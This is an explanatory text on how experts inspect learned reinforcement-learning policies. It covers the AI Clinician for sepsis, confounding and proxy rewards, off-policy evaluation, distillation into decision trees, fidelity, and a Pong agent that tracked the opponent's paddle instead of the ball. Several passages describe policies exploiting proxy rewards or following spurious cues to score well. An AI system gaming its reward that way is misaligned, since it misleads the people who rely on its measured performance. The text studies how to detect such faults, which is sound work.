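# Expert inspection of learned policies through decision trees, summaries and counterfactual tests

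## Learned policies and the errors an expert reviewer looks for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much numerical reward as possible. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation (the state) and picks one action from a fixed list. The situation then changes, and a reward follows, either immediately or much later. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action.

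A program can learn to play a video game by losing thousands of times. Learning to treat patients that way would harm them, so medical researchers usually train a policy on old hospital records and then use old records to estimate how well it would have done. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind and found that 45 had relied on historical data alone, while three had tested their policies in a prospective trial on people. Expert inspection can partly fill this gap in testing. Before anyone acts on a policy, people who know the field look at what it does and judge whether it makes sense.

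### The AI Clinician

The most prominent medical example is the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and grouped the steps into 750 clusters of similar patients, which serve as the policy's states.

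Each action sets the levels of two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). Each treatment has five levels, no dose or one of four dose bands, which makes 25 combinations. The reward comes only at the end, +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. If 70% of patients lived and 30% died, the average reward would be 40. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), for example, still uses the 25-action design.

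Komorowski and colleagues used the records to count how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. An algorithm can use those frequencies to compute a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The algorithm revises the policy until it selects the action with the highest Q-value in every state. A Q-value summarizes what happened to earlier patients whose measurements fell into the same clusters, without modeling physiology.

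The next problem is to find out how good the new policy is when all the recorded patients received standard practice, the treatment that their doctors chose. This is off-policy evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues used a form of importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of [probability of the recorded action under the new policy ÷ probability of that action under standard practice]

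The estimate of the new policy's value is an average of patients' rewards that gives heavy weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy advises and little weight to the rest. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians.

### Three errors

Sometimes the reward measures only a stand-in for the goal, and the policy learns to serve the stand-in. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, simulated men with metastatic prostate cancer whose doctors pause and resume a drug to hold back resistant cells. The aim was to delay progression, defined as tumour growth to 20% above its starting size. They also tried a definition from earlier work that counted growth only while the patient was on the drug. All three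 policies trained on that definition scored 53.79 progression-free months. A crude rule that withheld the drug whenever the protocol allowed scored the same, because growth during breaks was ignored. The existing clinical protocol scored 52.60 months by this measure and 29.58 once growth during breaks was also counted.

In other cases the reward is right, but the policy follows a cue that only accompanied the reward in training. This error is called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran to the end of the level without collecting it. Actions are proxy-driven both when the reward is wrong and when the policy follows such a cue.

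Experts sometimes disagree about which reward is the proxy. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that rewarding only survival keeps the policy from learning to treat low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival.

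A policy can also treat an association in the records as a causal effect. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment is associated with death. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, illustrate this with just two kinds of patient, healthy and sick. As an invented example, suppose a drug cuts deaths among sick patients from 60% to 40% and makes no difference to healthy patients, of whom 10% die. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 sick patients and 10 of 100 healthy ones. Among the 100 treated patients 37 die, and among the 100 untreated 15 die. A program that does not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones will estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death, though it saves one in five of the sick patients who receive it. If the policy then withholds the drug, its action is causally implausible, because withholding it would be right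 only if the drug caused the extra deaths.

The remedy is to include severity in the state, but this works only to the extent that severity was recorded. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points to the clinician's overall impression of a patient, which influences treatment but never reaches the database. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, note that no statistic can confirm that the records contain every such factor. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do. Grouping records into time intervals can also reverse the apparent order of events. Frost and colleagues looked at intensive-care records in which a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell into the same interval, and found that the order was reversed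 in over 70% of cases.

Severity can also confound results through the reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies for drug treatment after stroke on 44,894 patients, with a reward based mainly on disability at three months. One version appeared to outperform the physicians (p = 0.0002). Because disability at three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity, Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that the patient's condition at admission predicted. The estimated gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The subtraction probably also removes some of the real treatment effect, about a quarter by Rhee's calibration, but that is too little to explain the drop.

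The last error is to recommend actions that clinicians have rarely tried. An estimate based on three patients can be far too high by chance, and a procedure that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick these overestimates. Gottesman and colleagues saw a version of this in sepsis, where their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ-failure scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better even though there was almost no data on it.

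The data are sparser than they may seem. ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark made from the same hospital database as the AI Clinician, has 17,825 state-action pairs. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, count 2,238 with enough records to estimate what happens next. For the rest, the benchmark has to assume an outcome, and the data are compatible with very different assumptions. If an untested action behaves like the average of the tested ones, a policy that picks treatments at random yields 78% survival, the same as the clinicians. If an untested action kills the patient, the random policy yields about 1%.

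As a precaution, Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions they had seen fewer than five times. They reported in their reply that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors chose it 5% of the time or less, and the replication by Ji and colleagues found faults among such recommendations.

### How a good estimate hides them

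Off-policy evaluation can miss these errors because it uses the same reward and the same kind of records as training. If the reward is a proxy for the intended outcome, a policy that exploits the proxy will still score well. If the state omits a measure of severity, the evaluation can't account for it either. Where the policy departs from standard practice, the estimate depends on the few patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations.

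When Komorowski and colleagues evaluated their 500 candidate models, they included for comparison a policy of giving no drugs to anyone. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the models. When a no-drug policy is evaluated, a patient's weight drops to almost nothing at the first dose of any drug, so the estimate depends on patients whom doctors saw no need to treat, and most of those survived. Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in their own sepsis data, where one estimator rated never treating above every other policy they tried. The estimate for their learned policy also depended on very few patients. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients carried any weight, and those 25 had unusually short stays.

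In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept this account of the zero-drug policy but deny that it applies to the AI Clinician, which gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. This reasonably answers the suspicion that the AI Clinician scores well by withholding treatment from patients in general, but it does less to support the estimate of its performance. If a measure can rank withholding treatment above giving it, a high score alone cannot show that another policy is sound. A policy could also behave normally with most patients and withhold drugs only from critical ones. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes how the evaluation of such a policy would leave out most of the deaths, because doctors so rarely withhold treatment from the critically ill.

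Cruder checks are no more reliable. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI Clinician's advice. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. All three curves had the same U shape, with mortality lowest where the gap was small. Very sick patients receive large doses, so the gap between the actual dose and almost any modest recommendation rises with the severity of illness.

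Measuring the gap between a policy's predicted and actual returns requires running the policy. Frost and colleagues did this with simulated diabetes patients. Policies trained on data in four-hour steps, the interval that the AI Clinician uses, did worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data. Retrospective evaluation on data grouped this way had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

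### What inspection adds and what it presupposes

An expert brings knowledge that is in neither the reward nor the records. No calculation on the sepsis data flagged minimal treatment for the sickest patients as absurd; a reviewer had to know what untreated shock does. Inspection can also lead to the cause of a fault. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The policy was identifying patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when fluids and vasopressors were added to its options.

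Expert inspection assumes that the expert knows better than the data. This is reasonably safe for gross errors, but often not for finer questions, such as how much fluid or vasopressor a given sepsis patient should get, which nobody has settled. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* discusses the objection that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth, and adds that a system meant to improve on current care must sometimes recommend what the team would not have done. An expert can confidently reject a policy that leaves patients in shock untreated. A general shift from fluids towards vasopressors, which the AI Clinician recommends, is much harder to judge by inspection because it might be either an error or an improvement on current care.

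The display must also represent the policy accurately. Komorowski and colleagues fitted a second model to predict when the AI Clinician would give each drug, listed the variables that mattered most to the prediction, and concluded that the policy relied mainly on sensible clinical variables. Jeter and colleagues responded with a hypothetical policy that withdraws treatment from patients who have many other illnesses. Komorowski and colleagues thought the example favoured their method, since the list would reveal which variables drove the decision. But doctors reasonably consider other illnesses too, so a reviewer could see that variable on the list without learning that the policy uses it to stop treatment. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that "post-hoc plausibility is not evidence of causal faithfulness."

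Finally, reviewers can catch faulty behaviour only if it appears in what they are shown. Jeter and colleagues published the course of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their program advised no treatment. The program was their own re-creation, with different patients and one-hour steps, and Komorowski and colleagues objected to "proof-by-example" from a single hand-picked case. The objection applies equally to a single reassuring case. A review also does not carry over to the next version of a policy. Gottesman and colleagues repeated their training four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering, and the new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices.

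### Review before use and rejection in use

Experts can check a policy's decisions at two stages before they affect a patient. In a review before use, they examine the whole policy with no patient waiting. They can compare its actions across many states, ask for other cases, question the reward, and send the policy back for retraining. With rejection in use, a clinician at the bedside sees one recommendation for one patient and accepts, changes or rejects it.

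Suppose a policy advises no vasopressor for a patient in shock. The clinician at the bedside may overrule it, or may wonder whether the program has detected something unusual about this patient, since a single odd dose can have many explanations. A reviewer who finds the same advice in every state with a high organ-failure score has found a fault in the policy. But the clinician can see what the record leaves out, and may catch a bad recommendation from a policy that passed its review.

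Inspecting a policy and rejecting its advice in use also call for different measurements. Zhao observes that clinicians who accept, modify or ignore advice create a joint human–AI policy, whose results depend on the interface, the workload and the habits of the staff as well as on the program. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied how clinicians respond to recommendations based on the AI Clinician, so it concerns rejection in use, as does the intensive-care simulation with its deliberately unsafe advice. A high rejection rate in these studies does not show that a panel reading the policy would find the rule behind the bad doses, and a panel's approval does not show how a tired clinician would respond to a wrong dose.

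## Turning a learned policy into a decision tree

A decision tree shows an expert how a policy uses measurements to choose an action. It is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one measurement with a threshold, and every path ends in a leaf that specifies an action. An expert cannot judge a policy stored as thousands of numerical weights in a neural network, and a list of influential variables, like the one for the AI Clinician, does not show how the policy uses them.

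Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, show a tree with four leaves that balances a pole on a moving cart. One of its paths amounts to the rule that the cart moves left if the pole leans left and is turning further left. Anyone who has balanced a broom on one hand can check that rule. Most trees of this kind come from distillation, in which a fitting algorithm looks for a tree that reproduces the actions of a trained network.

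### Copying the network

The simplest method is to run the network, record each state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a tree to the records. The usual fitting algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), tries different variables and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the two groups most uniform in their actions. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. A group split evenly between two actions scores 0.5, one split 90 to 10 scores 0.18, and one with a single action scores 0. The algorithm then splits each group again until the groups are uniform enough or the tree reaches a size limit.

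This method is called behaviour cloning, and it tends to fail once the tree acts on its own. Suppose the network steers a car and always keeps it in the middle of the road. The tree copies the network imperfectly, so the car drifts towards the edge. The network never drove there, so the records contain no example of how to steer back, and the tree's next action is little better than a guess. A small error thus leads to states where larger errors are likely.

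Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger that collects the missing examples. They tried it on steering a car in a racing game, with a human as the expert to copy, and on Super Mario Bros. With a network as the expert and a tree as the copy, it works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
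2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Run the tree, and record the states that it reaches.
4. For each of those states, compute the action that the network would have taken.
5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds and keep the tree that performs best.

In the car example, when the tree drifts to the road's edge, the method now records the situations there and labels each with the network's correction. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives formulas for the general version of the method, in which the expert and the copy share control while collecting data. For trees, the network usually acts alone in the first round and the tree acts alone afterwards.

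In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues compared the methods by distilling networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on the classic control tasks and the simulated robots where they tried it. The simpler policies almost always matched the original networks on the classic control tasks, but on robots and Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best method.

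DAgger needs an environment in which to run the tree, such as a game or a power-grid simulator. Hospital records do not provide one. They only show what happened to patients under their doctors' treatment, and a learned policy would take some patients into states that those doctors avoided. Researchers distilling a clinical policy must therefore either accept the limits of cloning or generate new states with a model estimated from the same records, in which case the gaps in the records carry over into the tree.

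### Giving more weight to states where mistakes are costly

DAgger treats every disagreement between the tree and the network as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a small constructed example in which counting disagreements leads to choosing the worse of two policies. In a long corridor, the best policy walks left until it reaches a side door near the end, then goes through it to collect the full reward. A policy that only walks left agrees with the best policy at every step except one, but it misses the door and gets no reward. A policy that only walks right disagrees at almost every step but reaches a slightly smaller reward at the other end.

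Their algorithm, VIPER, follows the steps of DAgger but resamples the records before fitting each tree. It draws each state with a probability proportional to this weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

V(s) is the network's estimate of the total reward from state s if it follows its own policy. For a network that picks the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) is that Q-value. The weight is therefore the network's estimate of the most reward that a single wrong action could lose in that state. A state with two actions worth 10 and 9.9 has a weight of 0.1, because it hardly matters which one the tree picks. A state with actions worth 10 and −90 has a weight of 100, so VIPER is 1,000 times as likely to draw it. If the records hold 5,000 states with weight 0.1 and only five with weight 100, those five will make up about half of the resampled data.

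The tree can then spend its limited number of tests where they matter. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played the video game Pong perfectly, using seven numbers such as the position and speed of the ball to describe the state. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly too, whereas DAgger needed 7,967. (The nodes of a tree are its tests and its leaves together.)

The weight is based on the worst available mistake, even when the tree is likely to make a milder one. For example, a state with actions worth 10, 9.9 and −90 has a weight of 100, although choosing the second-best action instead of the best would reduce the value by only 0.1. Some networks learn action probabilities but not Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of the Q-value. The weight then reflects how strongly the network prefers some actions to others,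 which may have little to do with how much harm a mistake would do.

More seriously for a reviewer, any error in the Q-values passes into the weights. Consider the sepsis policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Suppose minimal treatment is really worth −90 in some state, but a few lucky survivors have raised its estimated value to 10, just above full treatment at 9.9. The weight is 0.1 instead of the nearly 100 that correct values would give, so the fitting algorithm will rarely sample the state. The tree may then omit the action that a clinician would have rejected. For a policy trained on sparse records, it would be safer to let experts give some states high weight, such as those of all patients in shock.

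### Choices that shape the tree

The person who builds the tree also chooses which variables it can test. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled networks that steer a team of simulated drones towards targets on a grid. Trees fitted to the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes matched the network in 78.2% of states. Agreement rose to 97.9% when trees of the same depth were fitted to 50 computed features that an engineer would recognize, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in radio range. These features also make the tree easier to read.

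The opposite case is a tree whose tests nobody can interpret. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), a network compresses images from the game Ms. Pac-Man into 16 numbers, which the tree then tests. Its first test is whether feature 12 is at most 14173.283. A reader can follow the tree to an action but cannot judge whether the action is sensible, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack meaning. In a later study, *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) also distilled a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft, where the inputs are physical quantities. That tree first tests the vertical speed, and one of its paths fires the main engine when the craft is falling quickly, a rule that an engineer can approve or dispute.

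Larger trees match the policy more often but are harder to read. In the drone study, trees with at most 10 successive tests on any path matched the network in 91.2% of states. A limit of 15 tests raised this to 97.9%, with about 1,800 internal nodes (the nodes that hold tests) in each tree. A limit of 20 raised it by another 0.4 percentage points and added about 2,400 internal nodes. The size needed depends heavily on the task. Vos and Verwer found that four leaves were enough to balance a pole that starts upright, but between 64 and 128 were needed when the pole starts hanging below the cart. Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot.

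Pruning shortens a fitted tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared several pruning methods. One merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the tree's behaviour. Others cut every path at a fixed depth, cut below nodes where one action already dominates, or remove the nodes that the policy visits least. Rarely visited nodes sometimes turned out to be crucial to the reward, so the visit-based method reruns the policy after each cut and undoes the cut if the reward falls too far. On a spacecraft-landing task, this method reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the average score fell from 236.5 to 206.4, although scores varied widely between runs.

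This check preserves the tree's performance, but the pruned tree may show a reviewer less of what the network does. Suppose a rarely used branch reproduces a harmful behavior of the network. Removing the branch leaves the reward unchanged or raises it, so the pruning method accepts the cut, and the reviewer can no longer see that behavior in the tree. If the purpose is to inspect the network, it makes sense to read the branches that pruning removes before discarding them.

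The tree's purpose also determines which states to sample. A tree that will control something must handle the states that its own mistakes lead to, which is the reason to use DAgger. If the tree will only describe the network, those states matter less, and it is more useful to add dangerous states that the network could encounter but seldom does. The drone study and *ReShap* both fitted their trees to states recorded while the network was in control. This is reasonable for describing ordinary behaviour, but it includes few examples of unusual situations.

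### Training a tree directly

Reinforcement learning can also train the tree directly, without first training a network policy. This is difficult because the usual methods improve a policy through many tiny adjustments, while a small change to one threshold in a tree can switch the action in many states at once. Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. It runs this policy for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected, shifts the probabilities accordingly, and fits a new tree to them. After up to 1,500 such rounds, it replaces the probabilities in each leaf with the most likely action. A neural network helps estimate how good each state is during training, but it is not part of the finished policy.

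With trees limited to 16 leaves, neither VIPER nor direct training was better on all 17 tasks. VIPER failed on tasks where the network it copied had failed. In crossing a three-dimensional grid, both the network and its VIPER tree scored 0, while the directly trained tree scored 49.3. Copying often worked better when the network was good. In the largest of three mazes with slippery floors, the network scored 0.64, the VIPER tree 0.62 and the directly trained tree 0.15.

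If the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are fully known, other algorithms can find the best possible tree of a given size, but few real problems meet that condition. Training a tree directly can also produce a proxy-driven policy, since it optimizes the same reward as any other method. Its advantage for a reviewer is that the rules in the tree are the ones that choose the actions, rather than an approximation of another policy.

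### What fidelity leaves out

When there is an original, the standard measure of how well a tree represents it is fidelity:

fidelity = (number of test states in which the tree and the network choose the same action) ÷ (number of test states)

The formula gives every state equal weight, however serious an error there would be. Suppose a test set has 10,000 patient states, of which 200 involve severe shock. The network chooses sensible treatments in the other 9,800 but withholds vasopressors in the 200. A tree that matches the network in the 9,800 and gives vasopressors in the 200 has a fidelity of 98%, and all its rules are sound. A clinician could read the whole tree carefully and still approve a network that withholds vasopressors from the sickest patients.

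Disagreements do cluster in practice. Farooq and Iqbal looked at where their trees and networks differed, which was in 2.1% of states, and found 68% of those disagreements in crowded areas where a drone had at least three neighbours in range. Only 7% were in states where a collision was close. They also calculated what the fidelity figure alone can guarantee. If the tree has a probability p of an accident during a run of H steps, and disagrees with the network in a share ε of states, then

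accident probability for the network ≤ p + H × ε

With p = 0.003, H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the limit is 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The researchers therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes. The measured safety properties differed from those of the trees by at most 0.6 percentage points, though the share of runs that captured every target differed by 4.4 points. The trees were a good guide to safety in this case, but the researchers had to test the networks to establish that.

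High agreement can also be trivial. One of the networks in *ReShap* pressed the same button throughout the game, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. Fidelity also doesn't track performance closely. In the spacecraft task, one tree agreed with its network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's reward, while a set of linear formulas agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4% of the network's reward. A more informative report would give fidelity separately for each action and for the situations that experts consider dangerous, and would list the disagreements.

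### A tree for a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) shows how a decision tree can perform well and still misrepresent the policy it was derived from. The study used a simulated grid of 14 substations, 20 lines, six generators and 11 consumers. When a line carries too much current, operators can relieve it by moving lines or generators from one busbar (a conductor that links the equipment in a substation) to another in the same substation, which redirects the flow without cutting anybody off. The policy chooses among 219 such actions.

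The researchers first trained a neural network, rewarding it for operating safely, leaving spare capacity on the lines and keeping the grid running. They then ran it and stored only stressed states, in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each stored state, they drew three actions at random from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear in the data with conflicting actions. They fitted a tree limited to 100 leaves to these records and, for comparison, a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees.

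They tested all the controllers, including one that never does anything, on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each, in five-minute steps.

| Controller | Size | Same action as the network's top choice | Average steps survived (of 6,048) | Episodes completed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural network | two layers of 256 units | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 nodes | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
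| Random forest | 190,628 nodes | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

In 99.9% of test states, the tree's action was among the network's three most probable ones, but the tree kept the grid running longer than the network it had copied. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network's training had not fully converged and that it still picked its actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. They also point out that the tree learned only from stressed states, where decisions matter most. A test in which the network always takes its most probable action would help separate these explanations.

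The tree is also fairly simple to describe. It first tests which busbar a particular grid element is connected to. One leaf, which rearranges substation 8, covers 89.6% of the samples, and most of the smaller leaves rearrange substation 3.

The researchers then measured which inputs each controller depends on by shuffling the values of one input at a time and observing the effect. The network depended mainly on line loading, meaning how close each line is to its limit. The tree depended mainly on the busbar layout, which 14 of its 20 most important variables describe. This method can mislead when inputs are correlated, as layout and loading are, so the difference may be smaller than it appears. Still, the two controllers often choose the same action based on different inputs. One plausible reason is that the layout reflects the network's earlier switching, so a tree can predict the next switch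 from it without using the load.

Dmitruka and Freivalds do not think this is necessarily a flaw, since operators also think about switching in terms of layout. But they warn that the tree's rules may fail when a familiar layout occurs with unfamiliar loads. In one episode it completed, the tree pushed a line above 120% of its limit for a short time, which the simulator permits. The study covers one small grid, and a different threshold for stressed states might have produced a different tree.

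### Controller or hypothesis

An engineer might review the power-grid tree and approve it because rearranging substation 8 makes sense in the layouts where the tree does so. That review covers the policy in use only if the tree itself runs the grid. If the network runs it, the reason the engineer approved may have played little part in the network's choice. The network might rearrange substation 8 in a different layout because a line is heavily loaded, or not rearrange it in the familiar layout because the load is low.

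A tree can also contain faults that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified version of Pong into a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in trials. A program that checks every possible starting position then found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and misses the ball. The network did not make this mistake. The researchers found the part of the tree responsible, added one test at the top that selects a safer action in that situation, and proved that the corrected tree never loses. The check took under five seconds for the tree, but they had no way of knowing whether the network lost from other positions. The repair was useful because they intended to use the tree itself, but it would not have helped them learn about the network's faults.

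A distilled tree therefore has two defensible uses. One is to deploy it in place of the network. Fidelity to the network then no longer matters, and approval has to rest on the tree's own rules and test results. The other is to keep the network and treat each rule in the tree as a hypothesis about it. This can be valuable, and one distilled tree exposed a shortcut in a Pong-playing agent, but a suspicious rule still has to be confirmed on the network itself. For the power grid, that would mean giving the network the same layout with light and heavy loads and comparing its actions. A tree without suspicious rules is even weaker evidence, because the network's fault may lie where the two disagree. The same caution applies to explanations that a language model writes from a distilled tree.

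When a tree performs well enough, deploying the tree itself is the cleaner solution, because nobody then has to check whether it explains the network accurately. The power-grid and Pong results show that this need not reduce performance. On harder tasks, such as controlling a walking robot, the tree may perform much worse than the network or grow too large to review.

### How large a tree people can read

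Kohler and colleagues distinguish working out what a policy will do in one state from reading the entire policy, and a tree can be easy to read in one respect and hard in the other. Each drone tree has about 1,800 internal nodes and no path with more than 15 tests, so a person can work out any single action in a minute or two. But reading the whole tree means taking in about 1,800 thresholds and remembering how they combine.

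A review before use needs to cover closer to the whole policy. Farooq and Iqbal advise auditors to extract small subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by following the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. This is practical, but auditors have to know in advance which danger to look for. Vos and Verwer say that even their 29-node tree for swinging up a pole may be too large to interpret completely. They could still explain parts of it, and noticed that its rules for the left and right sides of the track mirror each other, as the physics of the task would suggest. If the rules had not been symmetric, that would have been a good reason to look more closely.

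Two studies have tested whether people can follow a distilled tree. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* had 50 participants. Both studies gave participants a tree and four situations from Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers, the time taken and how far participants trusted the tree. The trees branch on numbered features that have no meaning, so participants had to compare numbers and follow branches, and could get every answer right without being able to tell a good rule from an absurd one.

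The larger study has further problems. *ReShap* presents its four questions as based on its own tree. The worked example of that tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, but the questions supply values for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in Qian and Zhao's older tree, so the answers probably concern that tree instead. The trees printed in *ReShap* also stop after three levels, while the fidelity and reward scores are for the full trees. The short and full versions are different policies, so the scores do not apply to the printed trees.

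Because studies with people are slow and expensive, Kohler and colleagues propose automatic measurements. They rewrite every policy as a plain Python program without loops or other shortcuts. They use the time it takes to compute one action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. Trees were easier to follow than neural networks as measured by computing time, but a small network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters as measured by size. The results broadly agree with earlier studies of human readers, which supports using these measures to compare many candidate trees quickly.

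Neither measure reflects whether the tests mean anything to the reader. Replacing "blood pressure" with "feature 12" would leave the computing time unchanged and might even shorten the program. Ringer and Tokic point out that counting leaves has a similar limitation, because a larger tree with clear variables may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure variables. Setting a size limit suitable for expert review would require a different experiment, in which experts read trees of increasing size that contain planted faults, and researchers record the size at which the experts begin to miss faults.

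## Reading a small policy for wrong reasons

A reviewer can go through a policy one rule at a time if it is small enough to read. In a decision tree, a rule is the path from the top to one leaf, and in a table it is a row that pairs a kind of situation with an action. A rule can give the right action for a wrong reason, and then it works only as long as that reason happens to coincide with the right action. A reviewer may suspect this from reading the rule, but usually needs a test to confirm it.

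### Questions for each rule

Take an invented rule for patients with low blood pressure: if the patient has received more than three litres of fluid in the last eight hours and the lactate level is above 2, give more fluid. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.) A clinician could ask these questions about it:

- Is each variable a cause of what matters, or only a companion of it? Doctors give large volumes of fluid to patients they judge to be very ill, so the policy may be using past fluid as a sign of severity. To test this, the reviewer can compare its advice for equally ill patients who have received different amounts.
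- Is the direction right? Fluid already given makes further fluid riskier, because the excess can collect in the lungs. A rule that gives more fluid because the patient has already had a lot seems to point the wrong way. The test is to change only that variable and see which way the action moves.
- Is the threshold sensible? The fitting algorithm knows nothing of clinical cut-offs. A threshold of 2.1 instead of 2 is probably noise. A threshold of 9 might come from a handful of patients, or from a default value that someone entered for missing measurements. Counting the patients on either side will often settle it.
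- What is missing? The rule does not mention how much oxygen the patient needs, which a doctor would check before giving more fluid. An action can also be missing, if the policy never chooses it in any situation.

Sometimes a policy receives a variable that the tree leaves out. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew a tree to explain a policy that charges and discharges a building's battery. The tree looked sensible but left out the price and demand forecasts that the policy receives. A reader cannot tell from such a tree whether the battery charges because electricity is cheap now or because it is about to become expensive.

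### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered a fault in Pong-playing agents by reading a decision tree. Their agents are concept-based, meaning they choose actions using quantities that people can name. One stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The next uses ready-made formulas to calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and VIPER then distils the network into a tree. The relations help because the tree tests one number at a time and so cannot easily compute a distance. Without them, the trees did worse on six of nine Atari games.

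The concept-based agent showed no sign of a problem in its Pong scores. It averaged 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. A conventional neural agent, which learned from the screen image, scored 16.4.

However, one path in the tree set the agent's move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This is odd because a player has to meet the ball wherever the opponent is. Delfosse and colleagues noticed that the opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random player run for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%, so the opponent's paddle was an almost perfect substitute for the ball. It may even have been the easier cue, since the ball flickers on the screen.

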